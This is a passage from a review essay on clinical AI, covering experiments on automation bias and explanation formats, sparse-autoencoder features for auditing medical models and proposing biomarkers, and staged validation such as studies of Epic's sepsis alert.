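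The type of explanation affected how accurately the physicians diagnosed, but there was no evidence that it affected their confidence or how useful they found the AI, so a questionnaire about confidence and usefulness would have missed the effect. The physicians also placed more of what the researchers call "simple trust" in local explanations, whether or not the advice was correct. That difference was only just statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.048), but it is what we would expect from a persuasive explanation like A.

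The 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed show the same gap. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI got wrong. Explanations improved safety in two of these, reduced it in two, had no effect in one and had mixed effects in the last.

### How often wrong advice misleads clinicians

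Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how far radiologists follow wrong suggestions. In their experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, and for 40 of the mammograms they made 12 suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes the experiment in a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

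Inexperienced radiologists were right about 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These falls are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions, not accuracy with no suggestion, so they overstate the harm if the correct suggestions raised accuracy above its usual level. The experiment also can't show how often a real system would mislead anyone, because the researchers set the error rate at 12 in 40, probably higher than any hospital would accept. But radiologists who believe a system is good may find rarer errors even harder to notice.

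*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers interpreted the same 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Some markings were false alarms, such as those on a harmless variation in the shape of a vessel. In the false-alarm cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

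The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted the false markings, while those in the mammography experiment were often misled. With only 30 readings per group, the aneurysm study can't establish that experts are safe from being misled. Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them either. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

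### Explanations that reveal the model's fault

An explanation is most likely to prevent automation bias when it clearly shows that the model is relying on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately created this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

Researchers showed 457 clinicians short accounts of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. There were nine accounts, and for each the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause (HealthDay, 2023). Two accounts came without AI predictions, and the clinicians' baseline accuracy on these was 73.0%. For others, the clinicians saw predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations as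 well, and the other 231 saw none.

| Change in accuracy from the baseline | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have helped a little with both models. But the 2.2-point difference for the biased model was not statistically significant, and even if it is real, the explanations removed only about a fifth of the harm. For the standard model, the confidence intervals with and without explanations mostly overlap.

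The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

One likely reason for the failure is the interpretability gap that Hildt describes. A clinician can't tell from colour over a patient's ribs that the model is responding to old age, and a busy reader may assume it is responding to the lung behind them. Each clinician also saw only a handful of predictions, whereas an auditor who saw several hundred might have noticed that the colour kept falling on bone.

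Clinicians may also not look at explanations when they most need them. Nagendran and colleagues (2024, summarised by Ud Din and colleagues) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced their over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result can't be due to poor heat-map software.

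### Explanations that match what doctors expect

Treatment decisions differ because a clinician can partly follow a recommended dose. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians choose insulin doses for 40 patient records under all three conditions. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each record. The explanations used a method related to Shapley values that also measures the contributions of pairs of input variables.

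| | No AI | AI dose alone | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

With explanations, the clinicians' error was significantly lower than with no AI, but not significantly lower than with the AI dose alone. The experiment therefore suggests that the whole system helps, but not whether the explanations contribute. All eight clinicians worked through the conditions in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement, even with at least a week between rounds.

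In ten more cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they contradicted medical knowledge, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior clinicians, which suggests that the clinicians were reading the explanations. The researchers changed the explanation but not the dose, so this did not test how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Their measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who kept the right dose but became suspicious of a nonsensical explanation might have scored worse.

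The way He and colleagues prepared the good explanations raises a harder problem. In early versions, a rise in blood glucose sometimes appeared as a reason for recommending less insulin, which makes no medical sense. The engineers took advice from specialists and added constraints that penalised such explanations. Agreement between the top ten items and the specialists' own choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

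But the constraints changed the explanation method, not the dosing model. If the model really had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the original explanation would have been faithful, and the improved one would hide the fault from the clinician.

### Written reasoning and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms in which a language model can present the same advice, in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed a free-text answer.

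One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
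| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges show how the result varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, "followed" refers to the first diagnosis.)

Only written reasoning gave a significant improvement over no AI. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the size of the gain is uncertain (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points).

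Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians identify errors. Their figures support this when written reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the plain diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with written reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. The 7.2-point advantage of written reasoning over the plain diagnosis seems to have come mostly from GPT-4 being right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, and from the radiologists accepting somewhat more of its correct advice.

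To separate the effect of written reasoning from that of GPT-4's correctness, the researchers also separately analysed the cases where its correctness was the same in every format. In those cases, written reasoning had no significant effect, although a regression that controlled for correctness across all cases still favoured it. The experiment is good evidence that advice with written reasoning can raise clinicians' accuracy, but weak evidence that it helps them reject errors.

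The radiologists showed little sign of checking the reasoning steps. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. They may simply have recognised the correct diagnosis once they saw it named.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the radiologist stops thinking of others. This is another reason for doctors to form their own view before they read a chatbot's list.

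Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could ask it for as much explanation as they liked, but evidently this did not persuade them often enough. GPT-4 is now old, and if newer models make fewer mistakes, rejecting correct advice will account for a larger share of the errors doctors make when using them. A design that only makes doctors more sceptical could therefore do harm.

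### Comparing the formats

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Ud Din and colleagues find that the effect depends a lot on the kind of explanation.

The evidence is thin. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They counted 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on decisions, but this total includes studies in which the AI's advice, rather than the explanation, may have produced the benefit. In one of them, by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map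 was not statistically significant, and when the neurosurgeons changed a decision after seeing it, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

| Explanation | Main finding | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | No significant gain over AI advice alone | 35 neurosurgeons |
| Similar past cases | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% | 16 clinicians |
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | Better accuracy than with a single prediction | 10 clinicians |
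| Counterfactual images | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction than with heat maps | 118 people who were not medical experts |

Heat maps are the most studied type of explanation and have shown the weakest results. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), 28 clinicians understood more elaborate explanations less well than the simplest version and diagnosed less accurately with them.

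Similar cases and two-sided arguments look more promising. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found that showing clinicians similar cases improved accuracy, especially among specialists. The same group (2025) reported that clinicians' trust better matched the AI's reliability when it presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think these formats work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives instead of glancing at a highlighted region. Their explanation is plausible, but a gain of 2.1 points among 16 readers, or any gain among ten, could depend heavily on one or two people.

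Another result counts against using similar cases as explanations. Gallée and colleagues (2024) tested a model that compares parts of an image with typical examples it has learned. They found that its explanations made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues classify this method as example-based but discuss the result under heat maps, which makes example-based methods look more consistently successful than they are.

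Mertes and colleagues' (2022) study of counterfactual images is one of the best designed in the review. However, its participants weren't clinicians, and the outcomes on which counterfactuals did best include trust and satisfaction, which are weak evidence of accuracy. Testing counterfactuals and two-sided arguments in a large trial with specialists would be reasonable, but it is too early for a hospital to buy a system because it offers these explanations.

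Ten radiologists rated heat maps and related methods poorly on prostate scans, mainly because the methods marked the wrong places. In a separate study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with an interactive explanation based on named clinical findings.

### Who benefits, and the cost in time

Less experienced people often gain the most from explanations. In the insulin study, accuracy improved significantly for clinicians with one to three years of experience but not for the senior group. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 members of the public judged whether extracts from radiology reports described something normal. They performed better with explanations than with AI predictions alone, and the improvement was larger when they had little confidence in their own judgement.

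But beginners are also the easiest to mislead, as the mammography, aneurysm and faulty-explanation results all indicate. Giving them explanations therefore makes more sense when the system is rarely wrong on the hospital's own patients than when nobody has tested it there. Specialists may benefit more from seeing similar past cases because they can tell whether the cases really are similar.

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's written reasoning averaged 189 words and its plain diagnoses 63. At 240 words a minute, the reasoning takes about half a minute longer to read per case, or some 50 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 scans. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit. When they adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage of written reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, so part of the benefit may depend on time that a busy department doesn't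 have. The 40 insulin records also came with a lot to read, with 1,030 explanation items in total, or about 26 per record.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of cancer staging, radiologists trusted the most in-depth explanation most, but it increased their cognitive load. A simpler explanation helped them check individual tumours but not the reasoning behind the overall stage.

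Real workloads may explain why some benefits disappear outside the laboratory. Carlile and colleagues (2020) put an accurate model with heat maps into an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the 45 physicians there did not change their diagnoses. But Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres with a real-time system that explained its output. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies of this kind, so it isn't clear whether the specialty, the explanation or the setting accounts for the different results.

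The best time to show the advice is also unsettled. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had very little effect afterwards. Sánchez instead proposes that clinicians form a hypothesis first, then treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. Early advice probably works better when the AI is right because the doctor has no competing idea to give up, but for the same reason it is riskier when the AI is wrong.

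Clinicians need the skill to form their own opinion before they can check advice against it, and routine use of AI might erode that skill. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study of doctors who had been using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When they worked without it, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI came into routine use. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If the doctors did lose skill, they have also become less likely to notice an adenoma that the software misses.

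## Ways internal features could inform a clinical decision

Researchers have tested heat maps, similar cases and written reasoning with clinicians. Features from inside a model are a newer source of information, with at least four proposed uses. These uses differ in who would act on a feature and how much harm a misleading feature could do.

| Use | Who acts | On what information | Cost of a misleading feature |
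|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before release | The developer | Features across thousands of stored cases | A wasted investigation |
| Alarm | A clinician who has just received a recommendation | A warning about a suspect feature | A needless check, or good advice rejected |
| Display | A clinician deciding about one patient | A list of features behind the recommendation | The wrong treatment |
| New disease markers | Medical researchers | Features that predict a disease | A failed study |

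### Auditing a model before release

An audit can help only if the dictionary contains a feature for the faulty cue, someone recognises it, and the model's output depends on it. The developer must also be willing to repair the model or withhold it. But an auditor can be wrong often without doing much harm, because a false lead takes perhaps an afternoon to check and no patient is waiting.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Glyph* what an auditor might find. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three pretrained networks, which summarise abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and obtained 4,285 features. Of these, 397 predicted at least one of 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after the scan.

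Some features responded to tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which Holland and colleagues warn could confound predictions based on a network's whole output. Two others reflected abnormal heart tracings. These two may predict heart disease partly because doctors order a tracing when they already suspect the disease, the same fault investigators found in Epic's sepsis alert.

The researchers also tested whether other factors could explain each association, adjusting for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and the ten most closely related features. Of the 4,463 associations, 1,198 (27%) remained after adjustment. A feature for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) lost 54 of its 68 associations. Cirrhosis of the liver can cause both ascites and liver cancer, so ascites can predict the cancer without contributing to it. A developer could use the same analysis to estimate how much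 of a risk score depends on signs of general illness.

That analysis shows what the features are associated with. To show that a particular product relies on one of them, the auditor still has to change the cue or switch off the feature. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends a similar check for explanations based on input variables, and says nearly identical patients should receive similar explanations.

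Features can also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied a small model of health records and found that only 21% of features were reproducible when training started from a different random seed. This instability matters less for an audit than for the other uses, because an auditor can train several dictionaries and investigate leads from all of them. A fault confirmed by experiment is real even if only one dictionary pointed to it.

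Auditing is the best supported of the four uses, but the evidence is incomplete. None of the medical feature studies described so far tested whether auditors could find a fault planted in a model without their knowledge.

### Raising an alarm when a suspect feature is active

Suppose an audit finds that an AI image reader sometimes diagnoses a collapsed lung because it has detected a chest tube. The hospital keeps the product but adds software that monitors the model's internal feature for chest tubes and warns the clinician.

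The simplest alarm would go off whenever the chest tube feature is active, so it would flag nearly every patient with a chest tube, including the many who do have a collapsed lung. A better alarm would rerun the model with the feature switched off and warn the clinician only if the diagnosis changed. It would still miss an influence spread over many features, as the influence of race apparently was in the discharge summary study.

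Even a fairly good alarm for wrong recommendations produces many false warnings. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the alarm flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 40 wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones.

| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
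| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the alerts are correct (40 out of 135). The clinician can't tell these 40 from the other 95, so the response has to be the same for all 135, and it has to be safe when the recommendation is right. Rejecting every flagged recommendation would be a mistake because the model is right in about 70% of flagged cases. A clinician who ignored the model and decided alone would do better only by being right more often than that.

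The clinician should check the evidence that the alarm calls into question. For the collapsed lung, this means looking for the edge of the lung on the X-ray and disregarding the tube. If the edge shows a collapse, the recommendation stands. This check is much quicker when the alarm identifies the suspect cue than when it only reports "low confidence".

The benefit depends on how well clinicians check the flagged recommendations. Suppose they would otherwise have followed all 1,000 recommendations. If they correct 30 of the 40 flagged errors and mistakenly overturn 10 of the 95 good recommendations that were also flagged, wrong decisions fall from 50 to 30. If they overturn 30 of the 95 instead, the total stays at 50. Checking all 135 alerts at five minutes each would also take more than 11 hours.

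A hospital could set a stricter threshold. An alarm that caught half the errors and falsely flagged 2% of the correct advice would raise 44 alerts, 25 of them correct, but it would miss 25 errors instead of 10. The better threshold depends on how harmful the errors are. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests an "override required" prompt for high-risk cases. If the original alarm triggered those prompts, seven in ten would interrupt correct advice, which seems acceptable only where a missed error could kill someone.

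Clinicians could also take the absence of an alarm to mean that a recommendation is correct. In the example, about 1.2% of the recommendations without an alarm are wrong. A clinician who would otherwise have noticed some of those errors might check less carefully.

There is little evidence that features are the best trigger for an alarm. The study of health records compared its features with the model's full activity for predicting deaths and other outcomes. In the tests closest to clinical use, the full activity did as well or better, with an AUC of 0.914 against 0.836 on one set of intensive care records. Those tests did not concern detecting the model's errors, but they suggest that an alarm based on features might lose some accuracy in exchange for naming what triggered it. Bakumenko and colleagues describe a simpler system that defers to a clinician whenever its measured uncertainty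 is too high. A feature-based alarm should outperform that system before a hospital pays for it.

### Showing features beside one recommendation

An invented case, built on an example from Metzger and colleagues, shows what a clinician could learn from a display of a model's internal features. A 74-year-old woman arrives at hospital short of breath. A language model, given her record, recommends treatment for acute heart failure. Beside the recommendation, the screen lists four active features: "interstitial edema" (fluid in the lung tissue), "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" (an enlarged heart), "congestive heart failure" and "Xarelto" (a blood thinner).

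The doctor could read "interstitial edema" in three ways:

| Reading | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model represents lung fluid | The feature is active, and tests show that it responds to lung fluid and not to similar findings |
| Lung fluid influenced the answer | The recommendation changes when someone switches off the feature or edits the finding in the record |
| The patient has lung fluid | An examination, a new X-ray or an ultrasound scan of her lungs |

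The feature may be active because somebody wrote about lung fluid, perhaps to say that they were looking for it. In the preeclampsia example, some of the features responded when the condition was only being discussed. Even if the model does represent the finding, it may have made its recommendation for another reason, so the Xarelto feature is worth testing. Doctors often prescribe the drug for an irregular heartbeat, which is common in people with heart failure, but taking it is not a sign of fluid in the lungs. The doctor has good reason to distrust the recommendation if switching off that feature reverses it.

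No experiment on the model can show that the woman has fluid in her lungs, because the model receives only her record. A second patient could have exactly the same record but have had the X-ray three weeks ago, before treatment cleared the fluid. The model's features would be the same for both patients, so they can't show which one has fluid now, and the doctor has to examine the patient to find out.

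Metzger and colleagues accept this limit, since they regard features as tools for auditing, not for validating a recommendation. They add that the output becomes more meaningful if the features for raised NT-proBNP (a substance the heart releases under strain) and for weak pumping on ultrasound are also active. That is reasonable for an auditor checking whether the model has picked up the relevant findings, but a doctor would do better to read the blood result and the ultrasound report, which are more direct evidence than features that respond to them.

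A list of features can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of heart failure at 50% and treats each of the four features as a separate finding that doubles the odds. The odds rise from 1 to 16, which is a probability of 94%. But if all four features are active because of one line in an old discharge letter, they count as only one finding, so the odds rise to 2 and the probability to 67%.

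The display could still help when the doctor knows something about the source. If it showed that the recommendation depended on an X-ray from three weeks ago, the doctor would know to order a new one. Metzger and colleagues suggest presenting features as a flowchart or in plain language, along with where the data came from and how uncertain they are. The source is probably the most useful of these, though a hospital could also link to the record without using features.

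### A trial of the display

A search of one preprint server for work posted since June 2025 found no trial in which clinicians saw a model's internal features, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The concept centre study came close, but its two readers compared the model's answers without seeing its features.

A useful trial could use the records of patients who came to hospital short of breath and whose final diagnosis a panel of cardiologists had settled from later tests. Each clinician would judge 40 cases, with wrong advice from the model in ten of them. The researchers would randomly assign clinicians to one of four groups:

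- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with links to the entries in the record that support it
- the recommendation with its features
- the recommendation with features taken from another patient who received the same recommendation

The last group receives a sham treatment. If its results were as good as those for the real features, clinicians would be responding to the look of the display rather than its content. Comparison with the group given links to the record would show whether features add anything beyond a simpler aid.

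A trial of the display should include some cases where the model is wrong and its features reveal the fault, for example by showing that it relied on an old X-ray, and others where the model is wrong but its features look entirely normal. A trial with only the first kind would make the display seem more protective than it is.

The main result would be how often clinicians accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Clinicians should also estimate the chance that the patient has fluid in the lungs, once after reading the record and again after seeing the display. If the estimate rose after they saw an "interstitial edema" feature that came from a report they had already read, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

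Suppose clinicians reject 40% of the wrong advice without features, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55%. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, this gives about 170 decisions on wrong advice in each group. But ten decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.1, the researchers need 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 323. That requires 33 clinicians in each group and 132 in all, compared with ten in the median study of explanations for medical images.

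### Proposing new disease markers

Researchers can look for disease markers by using a model's features to find out what it has learned about patients, and they may not need the model afterwards. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes one such attempt by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining neural networks. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active.

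Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used the Pleiades model to analyse these fragments in samples from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and trained another network to tell the two groups apart. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades. It used gradients to trace most of the classification performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most.

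Goodfire then built a much simpler model. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that proved useful most consistently, and combined them by logistic regression. It also built models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from. It tested all of them on 25 people from a separate group:

| Measurements | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
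|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The procedure is attractive because it ends with 11 measurements that other laboratories can check without using Pleiades, but the results are much weaker. With 25 people, fragment length could perform anywhere from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and the intervals overlap too much to show that it beats methylation. Goodfire's final classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire sees this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but the classifier would also fail if it transferred badly to new data.

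Goodfire acknowledges that features show what drives a prediction, but not whether that signal comes from the disease or from how the samples were collected. For example, if one group's blood stood longer before processing, white cells could burst and release DNA that changes the mix of fragment lengths. The company says larger tests are under way.

No one seems to have independently replicated Goodfire's classifier yet, and related studies give mixed support. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* examined 1,446 people and reported that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in an analysis of 645, but its public summary includes no accuracy figure. Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues (2026) studied fragments from 1,576 people, mainly to detect liver disease. In The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026), two of the lead researchers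 call their results for neurodegenerative conditions preliminary.

*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* found no significant difference in median fragment length between 35 patients and 35 controls (167 and 165 base pairs, the units of DNA length). This doesn't directly test Goodfire's finding, because Goodfire measured lengths in selected regions. The claim to a "novel class" of marker also looks too strong, because *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a review, describes earlier work that found notable differences in fragmentation between patients and healthy people.

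Any new marker for Alzheimer's also has to improve on existing blood tests, which measure proteins linked to the disease. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) gives interim results for one of these tests in 1,310 Swedish patients. After seeing the results, doctors changed the diagnosis for about a third of the patients and the care plan for more than half. Family doctors were around 90% accurate, about the same as specialists. Thompson's *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared the same test in August 2026 for people with possible symptoms. Researchers would need to show that fragment length adds useful information for patients who have already had that test.

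Holland and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They used an AI agent to search 342,647 papers for known markers of 21 conditions, and found 411 markers they could test in their own data. Adding ten features for each condition raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain for Alzheimer's disease was not significant (0.840 to 0.842), which is unsurprising given that the data came from abdominal scans and routine blood tests. The AUC rose from 0.824 to 0.854 for a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood.

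Their associations also replicated fairly well in other patients. Of the original 4,463, 69% reappeared in an internal test group and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of those based on scans and reports reappeared. However, the same team ran all these tests, and it took the diagnoses from billing codes, so some of the "future" disease may already have been present but unrecorded.

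A feature is more useful as a marker if someone can say what it is. One of the CT features predicted sepsis, and the scans showed severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which radiologists had not consistently mentioned in their reports but could now look for. Another feature predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. It was most strongly correlated with previous gallbladder removal, but that did not explain its associations. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a pattern nobody has recognised before. Until someone can describe it, a doctor would have no way to confirm it in a patient and no obvious treatment to offer.

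## Tests and safety evidence needed before clinical use

Most of the experiments described so far used stored records or invented cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the results. Before a hospital acts on a model's output, it needs to know how the model behaves on the hospital's own patients and what happens to those patients when staff follow the advice. Developers and hospitals can collect this evidence in five stages. The first three can't directly harm anyone, so it makes sense to finish them before starting the other two.

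| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer tests the model on held-back patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data | Poor accuracy, or a model that has memorised its training cases | Shortcuts and labelling errors that the training and test data share |
| External validation | Investigators test the finished model on patients from other places or periods | Failures caused by distribution shift, including many shortcuts | Faults in live data, and the effect on staff |
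| Silent running | The model runs on live patients, but staff don't see its output | Missing or late data, and the number of alerts a ward would receive | How staff respond to the alerts |
| Supervised early use | A few clinicians see the output, and a reviewer checks each case | Misunderstood outputs, ignored alerts and extra work | Rare harms, and how staff behave when nobody is checking |
| Trial with patient outcomes | Researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to care with or without the model | Overall benefit or harm to patients | Very rare harms, and the effects of later versions |

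Silent running is still needed after a good external validation. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, notes that accuracy figures for sepsis models normally come from retrospective analyses, and stored records can be tidier than live ones. For example, a stored record may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, although the result reached the ward an hour later. A model tested on that record would get the result an hour earlier than it would in use.

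### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis alert shows the risk of adopting a tool before independent testing. The health record company released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied it to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

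Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 843 of these and missed 1,709 (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so about 12% of the alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts came too late to matter, or at least gave doctors no new information. Only 183, about one in 38 of all alerts, were useful because they concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

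One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's figures differed from theirs because the two groups had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes. Internal testing can't expose this problem, because the same codes label the test patients. One external validation isn't conclusive either, since the AUC in published external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

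In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
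|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model outperformed the old one at every site, and its accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It therefore seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the first version did. But thresholds differ so much between sites that Michigan would miss far more than 40% of cases if it used Emory's.

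The headline figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts would catch at most about 42% of the total (0.60 × 0.70).

It also matters whether evaluators count patients or individual scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight developed sepsis at some point in the stay, but only about one in 69 of the scores above the threshold came within four hours before it. A nurse who responds to each alert as it appears will find the second figure more realistic. (Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the interruptions but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.)

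Running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care, so the old version ran silently while the new one alerted staff. The alerts could have made the new version look better than it was, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The new version may have had another advantage, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that it was built around Sepsis-3, the definition used to test it here.

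Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does. Meanwhile, Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Trials with patient outcomes

Few AI devices have reached the last stage of testing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed trials that don't name the product, but it would need to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion.

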